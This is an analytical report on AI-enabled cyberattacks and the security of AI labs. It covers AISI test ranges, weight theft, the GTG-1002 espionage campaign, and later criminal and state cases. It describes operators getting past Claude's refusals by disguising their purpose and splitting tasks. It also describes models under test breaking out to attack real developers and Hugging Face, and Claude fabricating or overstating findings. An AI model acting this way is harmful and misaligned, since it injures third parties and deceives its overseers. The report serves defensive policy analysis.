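# AI-enabled cyberattacks and the case for new security standards for AI labs and deployers

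## Background: AI models as tools for attack and as things to protect

An AI-enabled cyberattack is an intrusion into computer systems in which an AI model does some or all of the technical work. Attackers can use the same general-purpose models that write essays and software. A handful of companies, called frontier labs, train the most capable models. Many more organisations, called deployers, use models in their own products or operations. Both now run models as agents, which receive a goal and software tools and take many steps towards the goal with little human direction. An agent that can repair a company's software can also look for ways to break into it. The security of the companies that build and run these models has therefore become a concern for the public as well as for the companies themselves.

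### The stages of an intrusion

Security specialists describe an intrusion as a chain of stages. Booz Allen, an American consultancy that sells cyber services to government, lists seven in *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), which can be grouped into four. Attackers first find targets by scanning networks and gathering information about an organisation. Then they get in, perhaps with a stolen password or by exploiting a vulnerability (a flaw in software) with an exploit (a working means of using the flaw). The first machine they reach is seldom the one they want, so they move through the network, collecting passwords and wider permissions. Finally, they carry out their aim, which may be to copy out data, encrypt it for ransom or destroy it.

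Most of the work in a cyberattack is reading scan results, writing and debugging small programs, keeping track of which machine holds what, and sorting through the files at the end. Skilled people can do all of it, but slowly, and they are scarce. An AI agent can take on this kind of work at every stage. In a deliberate attack, a person still picks the victim and decides what to do with the access.

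At the start of 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review that over 100 experts helped to produce, described operations in which humans still set the strategy, divided the work into manageable pieces and stepped in when the model went wrong. Models lost track of where they were in an operation and could not recover from simple errors. The report identified no real attack that an AI system had carried out from end to end.

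That finding was out of date within the year. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, builds simulated company networks for models to attack. Taking over one of them requires 32 steps, from the first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, which AISI estimates at about 20 hours of human work. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 this Anthropic model became the first to finish all 32 steps, in 3 of its 10 attempts. The network was small and weakly defended, and AISI then built harder ones. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that, in every run they completed, two OpenAI models took over the hardest network, which had much stronger security and no deliberately planted way in.

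*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes large gaps in the test. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards (the training, filters, monitoring and account checks that limit what users can do with a model). The network had no security team watching it, no real users and none of the cloud services most organisations rely on. A configuration error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the models would perform against a company with alert defenders. It gives a better indication of cost, as the typical run of the faster model took about 15 hours and cost $168.

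The speed, scale or depth that AI adds to real attacks is called uplift, and it is hard to measure. Bengio and colleagues note that a rise in recorded attacks could come from AI or from better detection. In Axios' *New AI tools speed up known hacking tactics, early testers say* (2026), early users of the cyber-capable models from Anthropic and OpenAI said the models did familiar things faster and at greater scale, and more often turned a vulnerability into a working exploit. The December test is a partial exception, because the models there devised their own techniques. But even familiar methods can cause problems for defences that assume attackers work at human speed.

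### Model weights and access through an interface

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy can run the model without its developer's safeguards. The American research organisation RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry for a study of how to protect weights. It argues for guarding the weights first because training a model costs far more than running it. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million in computing, and training Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, not counting data and research. Running a finished model of that generation cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. A thief with the weights would also need the model's architecture, which is the plan of how the numbers fit together, and computers to run the model on. The architecture is hard to keep secret because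 so many engineers must know it, and a thief may be able to work it out from the weights anyway.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, points out that the limits on what a model will do are often built into its weights. Someone who obtains the weights can retrain the model to remove those limits.

During training, the weights usually sit in a purpose-built cluster that the developer controls closely. Once the model is in use, companies serve customers by running copies on rented chips, in shared data centres and in many places at once, and the same file may stay in service for millions of requests. For that reason, *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in a chip's memory, treats protecting weights in use as a separate security problem from protecting them during training. Customers also expect the model to be online at all hours, so a lab cannot keep it on a disconnected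 machine. RAND observes that defenders are helped by two facts about frontier models. The models take up terabytes, which makes an unauthorised copy easier to notice, and most work with a model does not require free access to the whole file.

A leaked model cannot be recalled, because even if a hosting site deletes the files, anyone who has already downloaded them can keep them or post them elsewhere. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its day leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about models from Meta and Mistral.

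When customers use a model through an interface, their requests go to servers that the developer controls, and the weights stay there. The developer can record or filter the exchange, correct the model for every user at once, or close a customer's account. Bengio and colleagues describe experimental malware that called on a hosted AI model while it ran. Such malware is easy to disrupt because the provider can suspend the attacker's account, and current models are too big to pack inside the malware instead. A government can also cut off access to an entire hosted model, which it could not do if outsiders already had copies of the weights. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the Trump administration shut down access to Anthropic's Mythos 5, then told the company it could start restoring access for a small group of approved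 organisations.

Still, the interface is an imperfect control. Customers can lie about who they are. They can also train another model on the answers they collect, a technique called distillation, which transfers some of the original model's ability without access to its weights. And some developers publish their models' weights. These open-weight models trailed the frontier by 6 to 10 months in AISI's 2025 tests and by less in its later tests, though AISI cautions that they may not repeat the frontier's most recent jumps. Guarding a leading model's weights therefore probably delays the spread of its abilities by months. Given how much changed between AISI's April and December tests, that delay is very useful to defenders who use it to prepare.

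### Misuse, theft and break-ins during testing

Discussion of AI and cybersecurity often runs together three problems that call for different protections.

One threat is misuse, in which outsiders use a model to attack somebody else. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that an attacker had used its models for 80–90% of the effort of an intrusion. Bengio and colleagues repeat this figure, which comes from the company's own account. The attacker was using Anthropic's service, so stronger security for the model weights would have made no difference. Measures that help against misuse include monitoring accounts, filtering requests and answers, and vetting the people who get the most dangerous abilities. Filters can also block defenders, because someone testing a network may type much the same request as someone attacking it.

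Filters on a chatbot's answers do not stop outsiders from stealing a model's weights from the company that holds them. Bengio and colleagues found no publicly confirmed theft of weights as of December 2025, but they cite breaches at leading AI companies, including an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems. RAND lists 38 ways someone might steal weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-in, and warns that a strong defence against one kind of attack leaves the others open. AI companies can protect weights as any organisation protects a valuable secret, with strict limits on who can read the file, encryption, checks on staff and suppliers, and guarded buildings. A private company may not be able to protect weights fully on its own, because it cannot see governments' classified intelligence on foreign attackers.

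Models can also attack real targets during testing. Labs and institutes run cyber evaluations, which test how well a model can find or exploit vulnerabilities, and they often reduce the safeguards to see the model's full ability. In one such test at AISI, Mythos 5 targeted real software developers and submitted a malicious change to one developer's code. The developer rejected the change, and AISI found no resulting harm, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Banning hostile customers or keeping out thieves would not have prevented this, so whoever runs the test must isolate it from the outside world and monitor it as it happens. AISI said it would add real-time monitoring and finer controls on network access, and it searched about 40,000 transcripts of earlier tests for similar behaviour that it might have missed. Because AISI is a government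 institute, a rule that applied only to labs would not have covered this test.

One event can belong to more than one of these categories. In July 2026, an OpenAI model under test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and research. The break-in was a containment failure for OpenAI and an intrusion for Hugging Face.

### Standards, frameworks, policies and laws

Proposals for dealing with all this come in several legal forms, and the names are little guide to which is which.

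A technical standard sets out requirements, or a common format, precisely enough for an outsider to check whether a system conforms. It is binding only if a contract or law requires it, and calling something a standard doesn't guarantee that it has official backing. For example, the security company OPAQUE has published an open standard, the Weight Custody Manifest, for locking model weights to approved hardware. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* that the standard's public demonstration used synthetic evidence and no real chips.

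A voluntary framework is a looser set of goals and practices that a company may adopt and adapt. Examples include RAND's five security levels for model weights and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can choose to sign.

A company that writes its own policy decides what will trigger extra security, what that security will be and whether it has kept its promise. Companies often call these policies frameworks too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which graded such documents, quotes a developer that promises to adopt measures based on RAND's recommendations "if and when" it sees evidence that its models are proficient in certain dangerous areas. The study gave the developer 0% for measurable security thresholds because it had set none. An outsider would struggle to tell when the promise took effect or whether the company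 had broken it.

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect those models from unauthorised access, release and theft. In the United States, Illinois enacted a law in July 2026 that requires large frontier developers to safeguard their model weights starting on 1 January 2027, as Nee explains in *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*.

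In practice, the forms depend on one another. The EU article is short, and according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the Code of Practice supplies the detail, including encryption, protection against insiders, independent testing, and measures against a model that copies itself out of its developer's control. The code is voluntary, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* notes that the European Commission plans to focus its enforcement on whether signatories follow it, which gives the code a good deal of legal weight.

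### Whether existing rules are enough

Many cybersecurity rules predate frontier models, including those in NIST SP 800-53, the US government's general catalogue of security and privacy controls. A control is a specific requirement, such as two-person approval for access to a file. Are rules like these enough for AI labs and deployers, or are new ones needed?

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, thinks existing security practices can address most of the problem. *EFF to Lawmakers* (Hoffman-Andrews, Noble and Daly, 2026) argues that stronger isolation and monitoring, both longstanding practices, could have prevented or limited the Hugging Face break-in, and that new legislation should only fill gaps in existing law. *EFF’s AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework* (McKinney and Python, 2026) adds that developers failed to detect most of the year's test break-ins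 until long afterwards. The EFF is persuasive about what good practice looks like. Its account also means that some of the world's richest technology companies knew, or should have known, what to do and did not do it. That failure supports making these practices compulsory at least as much as it supports leaving the rules alone.

The case for adding new content to security standards is stronger for theft of model weights. Companies seldom plan their security around a foreign state that has made stealing their files a top priority. RAND points out that even US requirements for critical infrastructure have not reliably kept foreign states out, and argues that protecting weights adequately will take far more investment than companies were on track to make.

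Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, written for the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, argues that safeguards should cover risky non-public uses of advanced models as well as public releases. A rule that applied only from release would not cover a break-in during earlier testing or protect the weights of a model that a lab has finished but not yet announced.

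Deployers may need fewer new security measures. After its April test, AISI recommended the basics to organisations in general: prompt security updates, firm access controls, careful configuration and thorough logging. By December its partner agency, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, was warning in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in frontier models changes the risk calculation for every organisation. That makes the old advice more urgent but does not yet show that it is wrong.

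## The espionage campaign run through Claude Code in 2025

The 80–90% figure that Bengio and colleagues repeat comes from a single case. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on Claude Code, a product that lets its Claude models write and run software. The company traced the activity to a group it calls GTG-1002. Nearly all public information about the case comes from Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November.

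The group targeted about 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions, and VentureBeat put the number at four. Anthropic did not name any of the victims.

Anthropic has high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. Logan Graham, who leads the company's team for testing dangerous abilities in models, gave some of the reasons under oath at a congressional hearing in December 2025 (transcript in House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). He said that the group hid behind a sophisticated private network, that its targets matched those of earlier Chinese operations, and that its operators kept Chinese office hours, including lunch breaks and national holidays. Office hours are easy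 to fake, but Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told CyberScoop that there was other evidence he could not disclose (*China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*).

In the same article, Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, wondered why Chinese state hackers would use an American product whose maker was likely to catch them. She suggested that they wanted Washington to notice. Graham said they chose American models because those were the best available. His explanation is simpler and fits better with the group's efforts to hide.

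### Who did what

People first built a software framework around Claude Code that assigned tasks, tracked progress and collected the results. Klein called this the hardest part of the work. An operator could then enter a target and start the system. Models of that period tended to lose their place in long operations, so the framework's record of progress probably made a large difference.

Anthropic trains Claude to refuse this kind of work. The operators got around this training by misrepresenting their purpose and splitting the attack into parts that looked harmless.

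Claude then mapped the networks of several targets at once, with almost no guidance, and picked out valuable systems such as databases. It looked for vulnerabilities, wrote exploits and tested whether they would work. A human operator then read the findings and decided whether to go ahead with the break-in. In one example from Anthropic, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a vulnerability, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the work.

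Once inside, Claude gathered passwords and other credentials and worked out which systems each one opened. People reviewed what it had collected and approved access to the most sensitive systems.

Claude had the most freedom when extracting and analysing data. In Anthropic's second example, it spent two to six hours extracting the contents of a database, sorting them by intelligence value and writing a summary. A person then took five to twenty minutes to review the results and approve what to take. A later Anthropic study, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), reports that a person also directed the final copying of data to the attackers' machine.

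Claude documented the operation as it went, which let the operators resume after an interruption or hand the work to colleagues. Anthropic saw signs that the group passed its access to other teams for longer-term spying.

### What the 80 to 90 percent figure measures

Anthropic has applied its figure of 80 to 90 percent to three different quantities. Its full report says AI carried out that share of the "tactical work", a shorter account under the same title says it was that share of the campaign, and Graham's written testimony says it was that share of the campaign's tasks. The narrower claim about tactical work is easier to defend, because the campaign also included choosing the targets and building the framework, which people did.

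The company says it based the figure on the tempo of the operation, the volume of requests and patterns of activity, but it has not published a calculation. Its two worked examples do not provide one either. The AI's share of the combined human and AI time in them could be anywhere from about 86% to 99%, depending on which human review time is paired with which AI run time, and an hour of computing is not obviously comparable to an hour of a person's attention. The figure is best read as an estimate that Claude did most of the hands-on work.

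Anthropic's other estimates are easier to interpret. In its shorter account, the company says humans made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each hacking campaign. Graham gave the House Committee on Homeland Security a preliminary estimate that one operator using Claude could do the work of a ten-person team. That estimate excludes the work of building the framework. Klein gave CyberScoop a similar number and said the operation was "not fully automatic or fully agentic", which is more modest than the company's claim of an attack without substantial human intervention.

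Anthropic first wrote that Claude had made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this the next day to thousands of requests, often several per second. Some later accounts still use the incorrect figure, including *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*, an analysis of the hearing by Rob Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation.

### False results and familiar tools

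Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up. It reported credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators therefore had to check its results, which used up some of the time automation had saved. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

An invalid password is easy to catch by trying it, but recognising that a supposedly secret document is already public takes some knowledge of the target. Such errors have probably become less of an obstacle since 2025. In AISI's tests the following year, newer models completed entire simulated attacks, which would have been difficult if false results had regularly misled them.

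The campaign also relied overwhelmingly on public security-testing tools, many of which defenders use too. Graham testified that the attackers used no fundamentally new techniques. The targets therefore had a fair chance of detecting the attack, because security products can already recognise much of this activity.

Most of the attempted intrusions failed. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, suggests that Claude's false results may be part of the reason. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) asks whether the group would have done better with more traditional methods. Outsiders cannot tell, because Anthropic did not explain why individual attempts failed. But a low success rate matters less to an attacker who can try 30 targets with little labour. Exposure may be the bigger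 drawback, since Anthropic says the group's sustained activity eventually led to its detection.

### Objections and replies

Many security researchers were unimpressed by the report, and their most concrete complaint was that evidence was missing. Reports on intrusions usually include indicators of compromise, which are traces such as the attackers' tools and the addresses of their computers, so that other organisations can search their own systems for them. Murray points out that Anthropic published none, so defenders could not find out whether the same group had attacked them. Anthropic also did not answer requests for technical information, according to BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025).

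Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others with which it had agreements. That helps those partners, but not a chemical manufacturer without such an agreement. Fuller disclosure was possible. The Stack noted that the security company Volexity had published indicators only a month earlier for another group that it believed was linked to China and using AI. Anthropic has since moved toward what its critics wanted, and its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) has a section of indicators for a later espionage case.

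It is harder to tell how much the AI added. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign but said outsiders still could not tell which tasks AI had accelerated and which ordinary tools could have done just as well. For decades, hackers have had software that automates parts of an attack. Anthropic's answer amounts to its ten-person estimate, and it has not shown how it arrived at that, so Easterly's objection stands.

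Claude could have done 90% of the work and done much of it badly. Dan Tentler, a security specialist quoted by Ars Technica, confused the share of the work with the rate of success when he asked why models would give attackers what they want 90% of the time when everyone else has to put up with refusals and hallucinations. The failures Anthropic describes sound a lot like the ones Tentler complains about.

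Anthropic also has a commercial and political interest in the story. It sells Claude to defenders, among others, and at the hearing Graham used the case to argue for export controls on advanced chips. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to get open-source models regulated out of existence. Meta had released open models, so he wasn't neutral either. Anthropic's motives are a good reason to want outside checks, but they don't show that the account is false. Parts of it are embarrassing for the company, because its safeguards failed and its product helped break into government agencies.

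MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, later added the case to ATT&CK, its public catalogue of attackers' techniques. The entry, *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign (C0062)*, is part of version 19 and breaks the operation down into some two dozen techniques, as one of the critics in The Stack had said a report of this kind should. MITRE is more cautious than Anthropic about who was responsible, and describes the group as having a "likely" connection to China. The listing makes the case easier for defenders to use, but it does not independently confirm Anthropic's account, because every technique in it cites Anthropic's own publications.

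ATT&CK can't be used to settle the argument about autonomy either, because, as Guru and colleagues observe, it has no category for a model that links the stages of an attack and decides what to do next. They counted 30 techniques used by GTG-1002, compared with a median of 16 among the malicious users they studied, but several users they rated as low-risk used more than 30. They still gave GTG-1002 the maximum risk score of 100, mainly because of how it chained the techniques. The risk scale is Anthropic's own, and Claude does part of the scoring.

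The broad outline of the campaign is credible, and Graham repeated it under oath. So far, only Anthropic's statements support the percentage, the comparison with a human team and the attribution to China.

### Detection by the model's provider

Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first offensive activity it could confirm. One of its automated systems raised an alarm, and people took over the investigation. Over the next ten days, they banned accounts as they found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

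At the hearing, Representative Seth Magaziner asked why detection had taken so long. Graham answered that the group had hidden where its traffic came from, misrepresented what it was doing and split the attack into pieces that each looked benign. It had also spread those pieces across many accounts. A filter that checks each request separately is likely to miss such an attack, so a provider has to connect activity across requests and accounts.

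Two weeks is also a long time at the speed Anthropic describes. If Claude needed a few hours to get into a network and a few more to copy a database, the group could finish a theft long before anyone at Anthropic investigated. Detection cut the campaign short and allowed Anthropic to warn victims, but too late to prevent the confirmed intrusions.

Even so, Anthropic could compare operations against all 30 targets, while each target saw at most the activity on its own network. Lee goes further and argues that the opening stages took place inside the AI system, out of the targets' sight. That is true of writing an exploit but not of scanning, which reaches the target's own systems, where an alert security team might notice it.

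Anthropic says it has improved its detection since then. By June 2026, according to Guru and colleagues, its most capable models had safeguards that block prohibited requests, such as those for large-scale data theft, as they arrive. Security professionals can apply for access to some riskier functions. Blocking requests in real time addresses the delay more directly than faster investigations would, but it still depends on recognising an attack split into harmless-looking pieces. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that every class of attacker it investigated had adopted GTG-1002's methods.

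It is less clear how much the US government can see of such cases. Representative Dale Strong asked what visibility CISA and the Department of Homeland Security have when criminals or spies misuse AI tools. Graham said he was not familiar with the specifics, and called for stronger channels for AI companies and the government to share threat information.

Anthropic could do all of this monitoring because the attackers were using its service. Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that this was an enormous strategic advantage, and that attacks using models trained in China would be much harder to detect. If a group used an open-weight model or stolen weights, the targets would likewise have to detect the attack themselves.

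## How criminals and other states have used AI since

GTG-1002 was one unusual group. The study by Guru and colleagues that gave it the maximum risk score also covered more ordinary misuse. Anthropic published the study in June 2026, and it drew on 832 accounts that the company had banned between March 2025 and March 2026.

### A study of 832 banned accounts

Anthropic found these accounts through automated monitoring and investigations. It banned other accounts for hacking in the same period, but Guru and colleagues included only those whose activity they knew enough about to match to techniques in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. They summarised what each user had done and listed the techniques involved. This produced 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques. The observations also covered all 14 of ATT&CK's tactics, the aims that techniques serve, such as getting into a system or avoiding detection.

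Most users wanted help with preparation. Claude helped 560 users (67%) develop malware, and 84% used it in some way to evade defences. Only 54 users (6.5%) used it to move through a network after a break-in. Guru and colleagues take this to mean that attackers seldom rely on AI for decisions inside a live target. That may be right, but many of these users may never have broken into a network, and some who did may have switched to other tools or another company's model.

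The risk score runs from 0 to 100 and has three parts: the threat the user poses, how much the model contributed to the harm, and the actual or potential impact. Traditional risk formulas multiply such parts, so a zero in one makes the whole risk zero. Guru and colleagues add them instead. Someone who writes working malware but has no known victim therefore still gets a score high enough to notice, which makes sense if the aim is to decide which accounts deserve attention. But the score does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

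Users who moved through networks with Claude's help had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. This technique was the best marker of a high-risk user.

The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues conclude that attackers are using AI for more dangerous work, though they accept that better detection may explain part of the rise.

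Better detection could explain much of the increase. The score relies partly on Anthropic's own automated filters and threat intelligence, so an account in the second half could have scored higher simply because Anthropic knew more about it. Users' behavior seems to have changed less than their scores. The median number of techniques per user did not change, and the most common techniques were much the same. Searching a network for user accounts, which usually means the attacker is already inside, rose by 8.9%, and automated copying of data rose by 6.2%. Building malware and other tools fell by 12%. These changes support Guru and colleagues' conclusion, but they look small compared with a jump of almost 23 percentage points. If many accounts were close to the boundary between low and medium risk, a modest rise in scores would have moved many of them into the medium-risk category.

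The selection of accounts affects the other figures too. Four in five users in the study misused Claude Code, but a coding agent leaves a fuller record than a short chat, which probably made its users more likely to qualify for the study. The study omits attackers who escaped detection or used only other companies' models. Guru and colleagues also treat each account as one attacker, but a group can hold many accounts, as GTG-1002 did. The study is good evidence of what people asked Claude to do, but it cannot show how common AI is in cyberattacks generally.

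The American telecoms company Verizon publishes a widely read annual report on data breaches. Its 2026 edition included results from 11 months of the same Anthropic data, so those results don't independently confirm the study.

### A Russian espionage group

In September 2026, Anthropic described cases it had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It chose the most notable ones and warned that they were not typical.

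One group, which Anthropic calls GTG-20006, spied on more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Its targets included government ministries, embassies, defence bodies and companies that make drones or drone parts. The group copied the mailboxes of at least two drone component manufacturers and stole the software for a drone's vision system. It also broke into a government technology authority in North Africa and took more than 300,000 national identity records.

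GTG-20006's most notable use of AI was to keep its malware hidden. Security products detect much malware by features found in earlier malware, so an attacker whose tools become known has to build new ones, which takes time and skilled people. GTG-20006 had AI agents check whether security products detected its malware. When one did, the agents modified and rebuilt the malware until that product no longer detected it. People still chose the targets, and they stepped in mainly to refine the agents' instructions.

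Anthropic argues that this shifts the burden back onto defenders, since attackers could, "at least in theory", now replace their tools faster than defenders learn to recognise them. The qualification is sensible because, although rebuilding a program changes what it looks like, a security team can also watch for what an intruder does, such as copying an entire mailbox.

Anthropic says its attribution is consistent with public reports linking the group to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that Western governments associate with Russia's foreign intelligence service. Outsiders have more evidence here than they had for GTG-1002, because Anthropic published indicators of compromise and Microsoft had already reported in July 2026 on one of the group's methods, reaching travellers through companies that run hotel Wi-Fi. But Anthropic cites Microsoft's report for the method of theft, and the account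 of what AI did is based on what Anthropic saw on its own service.

### Extortion with stolen AI keys

The other group of attackers wanted money. Anthropic suspects they were affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it unless the victim pays. They worked separately and used their own tools, but had the same goal.

One operator used software to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for passwords and keys that developers had accidentally left inside. Many of the later break-ins began with credentials found this way. Once inside, the operators typically gave the AI a general goal, such as retrieving customer data, and left it to work out how. Anthropic says the operators often did not understand the systems they had broken into.

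Another affiliate broke into a business software provider and used that access to extract data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The affiliate also copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations; these tokens let the holder into an account without a password. That took about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all of the work. In a separate case, an attacker went from one stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours, so such an attack would be over before a company that reviews its security alerts the next morning noticed it.

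The operators also stole their victims' AI keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a paid AI service. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The victim paid for the computing, and the activity appeared under the victim's name. Stolen keys weaken two of the protections of a hosted model, customer vetting and account bans, because the key's real owner may have passed the vetting and a ban cuts off a legitimate customer. Anthropic says the operators took the keys from its customers and did not compromise Anthropic's own systems.

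In all of its hacking cases, Anthropic found attackers using Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, which were generally available. It found none using its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, and credits those models' safeguards. Restricted access to Mythos may also have helped, and some misuse may have gone undetected. These cases probably understate what the same attackers could do with the best models of late 2026.

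### Reports from a security company

Anthropic's account draws on what it can see of attackers using its model. Unit 42, the research team of the American security company Palo Alto Networks, sees attacks from the victim's side, and it published two reports in November 2026 that support part of that account.

Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026) describes attackers who used an open-source framework for AI agents. They did not have to build their own, as GTG-1002's operators did, which Klein says was the hardest part of that group's work. Anthropic also found several groups using publicly available frameworks in 2026. Anyone can still download these frameworks after a provider bans an attacker's account.

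In *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, Dekel and Fakterman (2026) tracked several campaigns in which autonomous agents broke into different kinds of systems. The agents used standard hacking tools but left distinctive traces. These traces are stronger evidence of AI use than the speed of an attack, which ordinary automation can also explain. Palo Alto Networks has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells protection against these attacks, but it does not share Anthropic's interest in how people see Claude.

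### The attacks on Japanese companies

In the autumn of 2026, one Japanese organisation after another disclosed a data breach. At first, the evidence that the attackers had used AI was circumstantial. An expert quoted in ITmedia NEWS's *止まらない不正アクセス、背景にAIの“超高速攻撃”か 識者「使われていない方が不自然」* (2026) said that outsiders could not tell whether a particular attack had used AI, but that the features of the attacks made it unnatural to assume they had not.

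GMO Cybersecurity by Ierae published better evidence on 19 October in *相次ぐ不正アクセスの攻撃元の多くがAIであることを確認* (2026). The security company belongs to GMO Internet Group, a large Japanese provider of online services. Its researchers had already suspected AI from the victims' logs. When they examined the attackers' infrastructure, they found an autonomous AI system for penetration testing, which means breaking into a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The attackers had targeted about 20 Japanese companies with it, nine of them in the same line of business.

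The researchers then found six more servers that attackers were using for AI-driven attacks, again mostly against Japanese companies. Eight of the targets they identified had already announced data leaks in September or October. The American security company CrowdStrike had reported attackers using the same AI system against South Korean financial firms. This evidence makes it very likely that attackers used AI in a campaign against Japanese companies, but finding the system on a server does not show how much of each break-in it carried out.

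GMO itself confirmed a breach the next day. News On Japan reported in *GMO President Apologizes Over Cyberattack* that intruders got into a cloud service that investors used, leaked customers' information and caused some of them to lose assets. Casovan writes in *Notes from the AI Governance Center* that the attackers demanded $50 million. Stan (2026) reported in *GMO asks Japan for active cyber defence after hack* that they also threatened more than 70 brokers, and that GMO refused to pay and asked the government to use its new cyber-defence powers against the attackers.

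GMO's president, Masatoshi Kumagai, blamed the breach on "the explosive evolution and misuse of AI technology", but its link to AI is much weaker than the wider campaign's. His security company's findings, published before GMO confirmed the breach, do not tie it to the AI system. Kumagai also has a reason to emphasise AI, because he later acknowledged that specialists inside the group had identified the vulnerabilities two years earlier and that the company had not dealt with them adequately.

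Okada (2026), in *GMO熊谷代表「社内ホワイトハッカーが事前に指摘」も対策遅れ*, reported that GMO said it had moved cautiously because fixes might disrupt the service and other work competed for priority. Critics on social media accused the company of shifting the blame. Their criticism had some merit, because an attacker without AI could have used the same weaknesses. AI may have made it more likely that someone would find them, but GMO had two years to fix them.

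### The flaws in PHP

Roughly 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. In October 2026, two serious flaws in it, together called PHP2Shell, caused worldwide alarm. The firm link to AI in this case is through the people who found the flaws and helped get them fixed.

An outside audit found one of the PHP flaws in 2024. Greig (2026) explains in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that PHP's security team knew of no way to take over a server with it, and every possible fix threatened to break other software, so the work stalled. In 2026, researchers used AI tools from Anthropic and OpenAI to examine PHP, and on 11 August the security company Calif reported that the flaws were exploitable. OpenAI and two other security companies also found them. The PHP Foundation, the small non-profit that maintains the language, then made a fix its top priority and arranged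 for large hosting companies to receive it before the public announcement.

Calif accidentally published a video of its exploit at work, and the foundation released the patches on 21 October, a day earlier than planned. Attackers had been trying to exploit the flaw since 17 October, according to *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026). Casovan quotes figures from the chief executive of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. Attempts on its network numbered in the thousands over the 10 hours leading up to the announcement, then climbed to tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it and soon reached the millions.

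Very few of these attempts seem to have worked. On 22 October, German, Dutch and Japanese officials said they had seen no successful attack (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*). Companies and governments had nevertheless taken hundreds of websites offline as a precaution. Five days later, *CISA, security researchers confirm successful exploitation of PHP flaws* (Jones, 2026) described what appeared to be the first success, against decoy systems that researchers had set up to attract attackers. *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) then reported that hackers linked to China had compromised 24 firewalls and got into a network with ties to the US government.

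Evidence that the attackers used AI is weak. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026) carried a report that attackers had reached password data at a European government body and that there were signs AI agents had taken part. The article's headline now refers only to attempts, so this is not a confirmed AI-enabled breach. Attackers also don't need AI to make millions of attempts in a burst, since they have long used simple programs to try an exploit on every server they can find.

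Constantin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell* OpenAI's view that frontier AI had found the flaws before attackers did. Calif's report came two months before the first known attempts, which is consistent with that view. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, credits the hosting companies that kept the secret and patched early, but also luck, because the flaws were hard to exploit. He notes that Amazon saw some exploitation before the announcement, which suggests that a few skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves. By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted. The small number of confirmed break-ins cannot settle that question, because it is partly the result of organisations patching their servers or taking them offline in time.

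### How much AI helps attackers

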